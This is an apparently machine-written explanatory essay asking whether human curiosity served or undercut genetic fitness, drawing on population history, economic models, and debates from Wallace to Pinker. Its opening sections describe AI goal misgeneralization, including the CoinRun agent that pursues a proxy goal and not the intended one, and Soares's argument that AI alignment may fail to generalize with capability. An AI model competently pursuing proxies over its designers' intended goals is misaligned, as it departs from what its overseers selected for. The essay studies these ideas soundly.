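# Did human curiosity betray genetic fitness or serve it?

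## The question, and the ideas from biology and AI that it needs

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. In humans, it favoured curiosity, the drive to seek information for its own sake. Curiosity helped produce science and technology, which changed how many people are alive and how many children they have. Biologists, demographers and, more recently, AI researchers disagree about whether the result is a success or a failure by the standard of natural selection, which is reproduction.

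About 8.3 billion people are alive, according to the United Nations estimate in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, and no other ape has ever come near that number. Yet women in the most educated societies have fewer children than replacement fertility, the number of births per woman at which a generation just replaces itself (about 2.1 in rich countries and 2.2 worldwide). The contrast between educated societies and the rest is fading, though. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is now probably below replacement, and that poorer and less educated women account for much of the recent fall in fertility.

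### Fitness

Fitness is the number of copies an organism or gene is expected to contribute to later generations. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, an animal killed by lightning before it bred would be unfit, even if it had been the healthiest in its herd. "The fittest leave the most offspring" would also be true by definition and would explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility, which a glass can have even if it never breaks.

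Even the average number of offspring doesn't fully measure fitness. The same entry gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism has two offspring every year, while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady lineage multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the erratic one by 1 × 3 = 3.

Organisms also affect each other's reproduction. A worker honey bee has no offspring and spends her life feeding her mother's larvae, which looks like a fitness of zero. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness to deal with such cases. It also counts an individual's effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), sets out the bookkeeping: take the offspring an individual has, remove those it owes to its neighbours' help, then add the offspring it causes its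 neighbours to have, each multiplied by the relatedness between them. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8, hence the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. By the same arithmetic, a childless woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children has done as well as if she had raised one of her own. So childlessness alone does not prove that someone's inclusive fitness is nil. (AI writers usually say "inclusive genetic fitness" and mean the same thing.)

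### Drives, proxies and misgeneralization

Animals act on innate drives, such as hunger, without having to work out their inclusive fitness. These drives are inherited sources of reward or aversion that steer an animal's learning during its lifetime. According to a commenter on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued for this view in the late 1980s. They held that evolved drives track things that correlated with fitness, such as food, mates and kin, rather than fitness itself.

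Curiosity fits this description, though researchers draw its boundary in different places. *Metacognition of curiosity* defines it as a desire for information that brings no immediate tangible benefit, and suggests why such a desire might exist anyway: information is useful in general, even if a given piece of it is not. *Boredom and curiosity* compares it to appetite, with boredom as the hunger. Boredom pushes an individual away from monotony towards anything more informative, whereas curiosity pulls towards the particular fact that fills a gap in what the individual knows. The strictest tests demand that an animal give up a reward for information, gain no strategic advantage from it, and pay more when there is more to learn. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023), in *Comparative curiosity*, list those conditions and then adopt a looser definition, exploration that reduces uncertainty, because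 few experiments with apes can meet the strict one. (A good deal of science would fail it too. People study diseases partly because they want to cure them.)

A proxy is something an agent pursues that has gone along with the real target in the past but may stop doing so. Drives, including curiosity, are proxies for fitness, which is not in itself a defect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) repeats an observation from earlier work that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better on the true target if it trains on a proxy. Proxies can be simpler to learn and can give feedback more often, as when a person eats several times a day but has grandchildren only after decades.

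A distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a learner was shaped and those in which it acts. It can lead to misgeneralization, in which the learner competently pursues, in the new conditions, a goal that matched the training target only in the old ones. An agent that blunders into a pit on unfamiliar ground has not misgeneralized in this sense, because it isn't acting skilfully towards any goal. Langosco and colleagues make the definition precise by testing whether the agent's path is better predicted by assuming that it is optimizing some reward or that it is following an unoptimized rule. If the first assumption predicts better and the agent still scores badly on the intended reward, it has misgeneralized.

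Their best-known case is an agent trained to play a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right end of the level. Then they moved it to random places. The agent still ran and jumped capably, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

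The agent still picked up many coins, but not necessarily because it was seeking them, since a coin in a random spot often lies on the way. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a comparable agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, and a baseline agent that ignored coins got it in 55.5%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava might account for the whole difference. The remedy took only a small change to training, at least in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), got an agent to fetch coins from anywhere by training it with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

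Langosco and colleagues drew a comparison with humans, noting that evolution selects for fitness, while people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Curiosity is an especially interesting candidate because it prescribes so little that behaviour can change greatly even if the desire doesn't. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023) points out that the desire for knowledge once led people to try plants to see which were edible, and now leads them to launch rockets.

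In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that once an AI's capabilities begin to work far outside its training conditions, its alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its designers selected for) will not extend as far. His central analogy is human evolution. Selection for fitness shaped apes that ate and mated because they enjoyed it. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it.

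Evolution has no intentions, so nobody could literally betray it. Soares grants that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want". Biologists often describe nature, or individual organisms, as if they were maximizing something, but Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, finds no general justification for either description. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness, for instance when selfish behaviour displaces altruism. Here, "served" means that people left more copies of their genes with curiosity than they would have left without it, and "betrayed" means that they left fewer.

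### Three yardsticks

Humans have no agreed score like the one anyone can read in CoinRun, and part of the dispute comes from people using different scores.

The simplest measure is number of copies, meaning how many carriers of human genes exist compared with the past or with other species. Jacob Cannell uses it in his essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), which argues that humans are an evolutionary triumph. His critics in the comments prefer share of the gene pool, meaning whether a gene variant becomes more or less common relative to its alternatives. They also discuss the shortfall, the gap between how many children people have and how many they could have if they tried.

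A gene variant can do well by number of copies while its share falls. For example, two variants start with 1,000 carriers each, and one grows to 4,000 while the other grows to 6,000. The first has quadrupled, but its share has fallen from 50% (1,000 of 2,000) to 40% (4,000 of 10,000).

Population geneticists have a formula for the second result, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give in general form. If *p* is a variant's present share, *w* its fitness and *w̄* the average fitness of the population, its expected share in the next generation is

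*p* × *w* / *w̄*

With growth factors of 4 and 6, the average is 5, so the slower variant's share falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. It loses ground because its growth factor is below average, even though its carriers quadruple. If both variants keep multiplying at those rates, after five rounds the slower one has just over a million carriers but less than 12% of the pool.

Neither the number of copies nor the share measures how many copies the carriers could have left. Suppose that if everyone had devoted their efforts to reproduction, the variant with 4,000 copies could have reached 5,000, and the variant with 6,000 could have reached 12,000. The second variant won on both copies and share, but it fell 6,000 copies short of what was possible, while the first fell short by 1,000.

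A gene's share of the population can also rise while its numbers collapse. One of Cannell's critics imagines a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, although every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads until everybody has it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although the species would have been more numerous with it. The critic adds that this holds where the environment supports only a fixed number of individuals, and that while a species is expanding into empty territory, selection comes closer to favouring numbers. Another participant found share an absurd measure of success, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while reaching 100% of it would get a perfect score.

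Both have a point, because they are measuring different things. Share describes what selection favours within a population, and on that question the critics are right. But share cannot be used to judge how well a species has fared. Smith and colleagues note that relative fitness, the quantity behind share, cannot be compared across populations. They also note that models which start from relative fitness fix the population's size from outside, so the population never shrinks, however badly its members do.

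### Compared with what?

We need a comparison to judge whether curiosity served genetic fitness, and the fact that all humans are curious complicates this. A genetic variant that everyone carries has a share of 100% whatever its effects, so its share doesn't show whether it helped. We also can't credit curiosity with the growth in human numbers unless we have some idea of how many humans there would have been without it.

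One option is to compare humans with other apes. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano offered 21 zoo-living apes a choice between a transparent cup with one grape under it and an opaque cup. Before any hint that opaque cups might hold more, the apes chose the opaque one in 16% of trials. Children aged three and five, playing a similar game for stickers, chose it in 41%. After both groups had seen that a different opaque cup held a better reward, the figures rose to 68% for the apes and 56% for the children. So the apes explored readily once they had a reason to, but less than the children when they had none. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano attribute this difference mainly to motivation, though they acknowledge that the apes may simply have been more averse to risk.

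Humans and chimpanzees differ in curiosity only by degree. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025), Lewis, Ritov and colleagues found that male chimpanzees, like young children, would give up rewards to watch videos of others interacting. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in language and much else, so we cannot attribute a gap in the number of gene copies between the species to curiosity alone.

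Comparing more curious people with less curious ones removes most of those other differences and suits the share yardstick, provided that curiosity varies partly for genetic reasons, which it probably does. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, studied about 5,000 European adults and attributed 21% of the variation in openness to experience, a personality trait close to curiosity, to common genetic variants. But fertility records usually include people's schooling and not their curiosity, and schooling is a poor guide to curiosity. In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan* (2025), more educated adults scored as more curious, but education explained only about half a percent of the variation. A finding that graduates have fewer children is therefore weak evidence that curious people do.

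Measuring the shortfall requires the remaining comparison, between actual and possible births. The relevant maximum is the number of offspring who could survive to reproduce. A bird that hatches too many chicks may lose all of them, because food that would have kept a few alive is not enough for the whole brood. The maximum also differs from the number of children people want. South Korea recorded 0.80 births per woman in 2025, while the average ideal in a 2024 government survey was 1.89 children, according to CNA's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again*. The difference between those figures measures unfulfilled wishes. The shortfall is the difference between actual births and the number of children a South Korean couple could raise if that were their overriding aim, which is surely well above 1.89. To blame curiosity for any of it, one would have to show that less curious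 couples in the same circumstances would have had more children.

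## How knowledge multiplied the human population, from farming to the 1960s

About 4 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, around the time farming began, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The population reached about a billion by 1800 and is now 8.3 billion, roughly 2,000 times the number before farming. The prehistoric figure is a guess, however. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, mentions that some researchers put it at 10 million, which would make the increase about 800-fold.

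Population growth sped up over time. From 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC it averaged less than 0.00073% a year in Kremer's data, so the population needed at least 95,000 years to double. The rate was 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, which doubles a population about every 1,900 years, and 0.073% from then until 1600. It peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. The population doubled from 2.5 billion to 5 billion between 1950 and 1987. The prehistoric numbers are very rough, but growth must have been tiny, because even 0.1% a year would have filled the world long before farming began.

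The other great apes are the nearest thing to a comparison group. State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* estimates that the wild populations are roughly 300,000 to 670,000 chimpanzees, 367,000 gorillas, 115,000 orangutans and at least 15,000 to 20,000 bonobos. These add up to 0.8 to 1.2 million, so there are 7,000 to 10,000 people for each of these apes. The ape figures are imprecise because surveyors seldom see the animals. According to CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), they mostly count nests, since every great ape builds a new one each night.

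People caused part of that gap by hunting apes and clearing their forests. Western chimpanzees declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014. Humans before farming may therefore be a better guide than today's apes to how many of us there would be without much technology. During the 300,000 years before farming, there were between one and four million humans according to Kremer's table, and often well under a million according to Our World in Data. They were about as rare as the other great apes are now.

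By weight, people now make up 36% of all mammals, their livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone make up 38%, more than people, so a species can also become abundant through another species' inventions. The wild figure is the least certain, but better counts would probably change it by only a few percentage points. The imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals still weighed about as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, with each group at roughly 200 million tonnes. Since then, the total for people and their domesticated mammals has grown to 1,100 million tonnes, while the total for wild mammals has more than halved.

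### More people, but not richer ones

For most of this history, better techniques did not make people much richer. The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798. A new technique raises the harvest, families eat better, and more of their children survive. More people then share the same land, where each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again, leaving a larger population that lives about as well as before.

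Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turn this into a model in which each child has a single parent, who spends a fixed fraction of income on children. Suppose that fraction is a quarter and raising a child costs 20 units. An adult with an income of 80 then raises exactly one child, and the population holds steady. The population grows if income is above 80 and shrinks if it is below. This threshold doesn't depend on the level of technology.

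If a better plough raises everyone's income to 88, each adult raises 1.1 children and the population grows. If 1% more workers on the same land lower output per worker by about a third of 1%, growth stops when there are a third more people, each earning 80 again. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which left the survivors with more land each. Under this model, their incomes would rise and then fall back as the population recovered.

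Under these conditions, nearly all the gains from knowledge went into increasing the population. Measured only by the number of gene copies, this was close to the best possible result.

Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction on 147 present-day countries. They used the number of years since people in each place had taken up farming as a stand-in for technology, because early farmers generally had more advanced transport and writing later on. After adjusting for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent, a 1% longer history of farming went with a population about 1.1% denser in 1500. Something else, such as a better-educated population, might have caused both early farming and high density. To address this, they analyzed 96 of the countries using only the differences in farming dates that they could trace to how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication had lived there.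 This raised the estimated effect in those 96 countries from 1.4% to 2.1%.

They found no statistically significant effect on income per person, and their estimates were about a tenth of those for population density. This fits Malthus well, but historical incomes are harder to reconstruct than populations and are available for fewer countries, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect on living standards.

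### Kremer's model

Malthus's mechanism explains why population followed technology, but not why both accelerated. Kremer argues that they accelerated because more people have more ideas, and his argument requires only a few assumptions.

Let *A* be the level of technology and *p* the population, with the amount of land fixed. Total output is

*Y* = *A* × *p*^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so that each extra worker adds less than the last. Output per person is therefore

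*y* = *A* × *p*^(α − 1)

which falls as the population grows. The Malthusian assumption is that the population adjusts until *y* equals some subsistence income *ȳ*. Solving for *p* gives the number of people that a given technology can support:

*p* = (*A* / *ȳ*)^(1/(1 − α))

The growth rate of population is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

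The other half of the model concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An idea also costs no more to invent when a million people use it than when ten do. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If *g* stands for inventiveness per person, technology grows at the rate *g* × *p*. Putting the two halves together,

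growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve and named their paper after the date it gave, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. That date passed last month, but the rule had already stopped working in the 1960s. Kremer attributes this to rising incomes, because once people are well above subsistence, getting richer no longer leads them to have more children.

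Before that, Kremer's model worked surprisingly well. It implies that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which means an exponent of 1. Between 1500 and 1900 the population rose a little less than fourfold, and its annual growth rate rose a little more than threefold, from 0.25% to 0.83%. Kremer compared growth with population over 37 periods since one million BC. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the most recent ones.

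Still, many things have increased over the last few thousand years, so a correlation between two accelerating series is not strong evidence that one caused the other. Kremer's second test compares populations that were cut off from each other by rising seas when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC. If more people meant more ideas, the larger land masses should have pulled ahead, and they had done so by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact.

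| Land mass | Area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited land masses would rank by technology in order of size only one time in 24.

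That calculation assumes that only size could explain how the four regions rank. But the Old World also had more animals and plants worth domesticating, which Ashraf and Galor use to explain who farmed first. With only four cases, we can't tell whether Eurasia led because it had more inventors or because it had better species to domesticate. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the density that the Americas reached, even on a low estimate of their population. I take the test as decent evidence that isolation and small numbers hold technology back, but as weak evidence for the exact formula.

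### Richer men left more children

If income limits how many children survive, richer families within a society should also have more surviving children than poorer ones. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, checked this with wills that Englishmen made between 1585 and 1638, and found that the richest left twice as many children as the poorest. In the 2,731 wills covered by *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter of Clark's later book *A Farewell to Alms*, men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed about 2.07 surviving children to replace himself, because some of them would still die young.

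Poor men might have left some children out of their wills because they had nothing to give them. Clark checked this by counting daughters, whom fathers were most likely to omit because many had already received a dowry. The wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, close to the expected ratio of about 1.03, so few children can be missing.

These figures are about share of the gene pool, whereas the world totals are about number of copies. Any heritable trait that helped an Englishman get rich was probably becoming more common, but it is unclear whether curiosity was such a trait. Wealth predicted surviving children much better than literacy did, which weakens the case for curiosity. Rich men also left their sons money, which could have produced large families for generations even if genes played no part. High rank did little good without safety. English aristocrats, who often died violently,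 barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679. After about 1870, the reproductive advantage of the rich became a disadvantage.

### Fewer deaths and larger harvests

A woman in pre-industrial England had about five children, of whom two survived. In the 1960s women worldwide still had more than five on average, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), but by then most of the children survived. The population grew fast because death rates fell long before birth rates did.

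*Pathways of Density Dependence and Natural Selection in Modern Humans* (DeLong, 2024) describes the change in ecological terms. Crowding normally slows population growth because food runs short, infections spread and waste builds up. People held off these effects by expanding the supply of food, energy and medical care at least as fast as their own numbers grew.

Vaccination was an early step. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tested a rural belief that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, could not catch smallpox. He infected a boy with cowpox and later inoculated him with smallpox, but the boy did not develop the disease. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated.

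The contribution of sanitation is less certain. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, reexamined 25 cities and found that water treatment, sewage treatment and milk standards each explained little of the decline.

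Greater wealth and better food seem to explain only a small part of why people lived longer. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), Samuel Preston compared countries at the same level of income in different decades and found that life expectancy was much higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He attributed 75–90% of the worldwide gain over that period to something other than countries' own rising incomes. Medical and public health knowledge that crossed borders is the obvious candidate, though his method measures what income fails to explain and doesn't identify the cause directly.

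All these survivors needed food, and plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can't use it in that form. Farmers had relied on manure, imported minerals, and crops such as beans, whose root bacteria capture nitrogen. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen under high pressure, over a catalyst, to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process within four years.

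Erisman, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that fertilizer made from synthetic ammonia fed 48% of the people then alive. The same share today would be about 4 billion people. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil had earlier estimated about 40% for around 2000. Without this fertilizer, people would presumably have eaten less meat and ploughed more land, so these figures don't mean that half of humanity would never have been born. Most of the fertilizer came after 1950, so it did less to cause the 1963 peak in population growth than to feed the billions of people born later.

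### How much of this was curiosity?

The further back one traces an invention, the more its motives alternate between practical need and curiosity, as the history of ammonia synthesis shows. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists found a way to capture nitrogen from the air, and BASF later funded Haber's work because it expected to make money. But Haber also used thermodynamics to work out which temperatures and pressures were worth trying. Scientists had developed much of that theory because they wanted to understand heat and chemical reactions, though the subject had begun in part with attempts to improve steam engines.

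The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), separates knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine without knowing what a virus was, and for more than 80 years nobody made a comparable vaccine against another disease. Then Louis Pasteur, who understood that microbes cause infections, produced several within a few years. Mokyr argues that inventions before the eighteenth century tended to stall because people didn't know why they worked, and that progress continued afterwards because Europeans had begun to collect explanations and share them with people who made things. This is the best case for curiosity, since curious people look for explanations. But many of the people Mokyr describes studied nature hoping it would be useful, which doesn't meet the strict definition of curiosity.

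Other historians put more weight on profit. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), points out that labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself there but would have lost money elsewhere. That can explain where people adopted steam engines even if the British were no more curious than their neighbours.

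Need alone is a weaker explanation for invention. The economist Ester Boserup argued that people adopt new techniques when their population outgrows what the old techniques can support. Kremer objects that if need alone drove invention, people should have invented less as they became richer, but incomes and invention rose together.

Imitation may have mattered more than any of these, at least before modern science. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the parts, and let some of them stand for days before cooking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves some of the poison, and the harm can take years to show. A curious cook who left out steps would therefore conclude that most of them were pointless, and would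 slowly poison the family. Copying every step is safer, even for a cook who doesn't know why the steps matter.

Henrich applied a related idea to Tasmania in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, most learners end up slightly worse than the expert they copy, and a few end up better. A large population nearly always includes some who end up better, so its skills improve, while a small one often has none and its skills decay. Tasmanians did stop making bone tools that their ancestors had made. Henrich's idea offers a second explanation for Kremer's comparison of land masses, that large populations did well because they forgot less. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't show the link between population size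 and cultural complexity that such models predict.

Nobody can put a percentage on curiosity's share from this evidence. In Kremer's equation, curiosity would be part of *g*, along with luck, intelligence, institutions and the hope of profit, and *g* is multiplied by the number of people. When causes multiply each other, removing any one of them can remove most of the result, so their separate contributions needn't add up to 100%. To isolate curiosity's effect, one would want to compare societies that differed in curiosity and little else, but there are none in the historical record.

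The timing suggests that curiosity alone was not enough to multiply the human population. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* puts the age of anatomically modern humans at about 200,000 years and describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of that time. Those people were probably about as curious as we are, since chimpanzees and small children share some of the same drive. If so, curiosity was present for some 190,000 years while humans remained about as rare as other apes.

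## Why natural selection would favour curiosity: Wallace's puzzle of 1869 and later answers

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought that selection could not explain why people had brains capable of science so long before anyone practised it. He raised the problem in April 1869, at the end of a review of two geology books, and set it out fully in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870).

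Wallace, like Darwin, held that selection preserves whatever helps an organism at the time, so it can't build an organ for later use. In the skull collections he relied on, the space for the brain averaged 94 cubic inches in Europeans and 82 in Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians, compared with 28 in an orangutan and 30 to 34 in a gorilla. Foragers, whom he called savages, therefore had brains nearly as large as Europeans'. But he believed they did little with them that animals couldn't do, since wolves also hunt in packs and foxes also store food. He argued that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for such a life, so selection could not have produced the one they had.

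Wallace thought that selection also failed to explain why people had "intense yearning for abstract truth" as well as a capacity for mathematics. The yearning had appeared long before it had many practical uses. He inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers had guided the evolution of wheat and the London dray-horse. He pointed out that someone who understood evolution but had never heard of farming might wrongly refuse to believe that anyone had bred the dray-horse.

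Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869*, replied that he differed "grievously" from Wallace about humans and saw no need for an additional cause. He answered more fully in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex, Vol. I* (1871), disputing Wallace's picture of how foragers live. He pointed out that foragers made traps, weapons and canoes, used fire, and detoxified poisonous roots. Darwin credited these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, which would have helped people survive.

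Darwin also argued that other animals are curious. At the London Zoo he put a live snake in a paper bag and left it in the monkeys' cage. The monkeys were terrified of snakes, but one after another they came back to peep into the bag. He knew that curiosity could be dangerous, because hunters could lure deer within range by behaving oddly.

Another weakness in Wallace's argument is that he compared foragers with apes, when their main rivals were other people. A hunter who is slightly cleverer than the neighbours can gain an advantage however clever they already are, so selection for intelligence need not stop just above the level of a gorilla.

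### By-products and reused parts

Darwin's reply accounts for traps and canoes better than for geometry, which no forager needed. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin described another possibility in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the tapering spaces that form wherever a dome rests on rounded arches, whether or not the architect wants them. They are by-products of the design, although the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that the spaces look like its purpose. Gould and Lewontin argued that some traits of organisms are by-products too.

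Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation", in a 1982 paper of that name, for a feature that is useful now in a way that selection did not originally favour. Feathers, for instance, may have kept animals warm before they helped any fly. Gould had already applied the idea to Wallace's puzzle in a 1980 essay, which compared the brain to a computer that a factory installs to issue paychecks but that can also analyse election returns. Similarly, the ability to do mathematics could have come with a brain that helped foragers in other ways, even if mathematics itself never helped them.

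If abstract abilities are by-products, many societies should lack them, and people should need years of teaching to acquire them. Mathematics fits this description well. But the by-product explanation also fits almost any ability that nobody can connect to our ancestors' reproduction, which makes it hard to refute. It also doesn't explain why large brains evolved. They use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so some benefit must have outweighed these disadvantages.

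Curiosity itself looks much less like a by-product than mathematics does. Babies and monkeys show it without any teaching.

### The cognitive niche

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, proposes a benefit that outweighed the disadvantages. He builds on John Tooby and Irven DeVore's observation that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences. Most predators and grazers overcome these defences by evolving better teeth or livers. People can work out new traps or ways of removing poison within one lifetime, which is too fast for the plants and animals they eat to evolve a response.

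Pinker's best example contradicts Wallace's low opinion of foragers' mental lives. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn crusts from old termite nests there, because they smoke heavily, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. Then they listen at the ground for movement and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a hunter knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow. His companions heard where the knot was knocking, dug there, and found the animal at the first attempt.

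Such skills take a long time to learn. According to figures Pinker cites from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, male hunter-gatherers eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Language makes learning them more worthwhile, because people can teach others a skill, such as fishing, without losing it themselves.

Pinker uses metaphor and combination to explain how people could move from reasoning about armadillos to reasoning about science. A messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, and an inheritance can go to Fred. We use the same verb for both and draw the same inference, that whatever "went" is now in the new place and no longer in the old one. Similarly, someone can force a door or force a person, and in both cases we conclude that things would have stayed as they were without the force. Pinker suggests that people reuse their understanding of position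 to think about the value of a variable, and their understanding of force to think about causes, and that they can combine such ideas to build the reasoning that science requires.

Children's mistakes offer some evidence that these metaphors are more than memorized figures of speech. One child asked for "any reading behind the dinner", meaning after it, a phrase the child probably didn't hear from an adult. Experiments also show that a spatial task interferes with thinking about time.

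Pinker's theory predicts that science should feel unnatural, and for most people it does. Without teaching, people tend to count "one, two, many" and to think that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out. But the by-product account predicts this too, so these observations don't favour either theory. Pinker's theory more distinctively predicts that genes with specific effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour should show signs of past selection. Pinker cited FOXP2, a gene in which mutations impair speech, but that example has since weakened. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), examined a larger and more varied set of genomes and did not find the recent burst of selection that earlier researchers had reported.

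Pinker and Gould disagree less than it seems. Pinker sees no need to give exaptation a primary role in the evolution of the mind, yet his account of science relies on it, because he argues that people do science with faculties that evolved for tools and cooperation. Both sides can agree that selection never favoured calculus, but they disagree about how far the mental faculties behind it evolved for reasoning. Some techniques that look like products of individual reasoning may also, like the preparation of manioc, owe more to copying.

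### Why not just get hungry?

An ability to reason doesn't explain a desire for truth. Natural selection might have produced people who could investigate anything but did so only when they wanted food.

Consider a forager who gathers five meals a day in a familiar valley. Next door is an unexplored valley. One in five such valleys is rich and yields nine meals a day, while the others yield two. A first day there brings an average of

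0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 meals

which is 1.6 fewer than staying at home. A forager who cared only about tomorrow's food would never go.

But the visit also reveals which kind of valley it is. If it is rich, the forager can move there and gain four extra meals on every later day. If it is poor, the forager can go home and lose nothing more. The chance of a rich valley is 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.8 meals for each remaining day. With *n* days left after the visit, the trip is worth

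0.8*n* − 1.6

meals. This is positive whenever more than two days remain, and with 30 days left it comes to 22.4 meals, even though the visit itself will disappoint four times out of five. The 0.8*n* is the value of the information, meaning what the forager gains by being able to choose after finding out.

To calculate this, the forager would need to know how often valleys are rich, how rich they are, and how long conditions will last. Learning this from experience is slow. Even when one valley in five is rich, a forager who tries ten has an 11% chance of finding no rich ones, and by then much of the time in which the answer would be useful has passed.

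Learning directly what leads to children would be slower still. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth. At that rate, more than a third of couples would have no child after 50 encounters. The others would have to work out, months later, which of the many things they had done had caused the birth.

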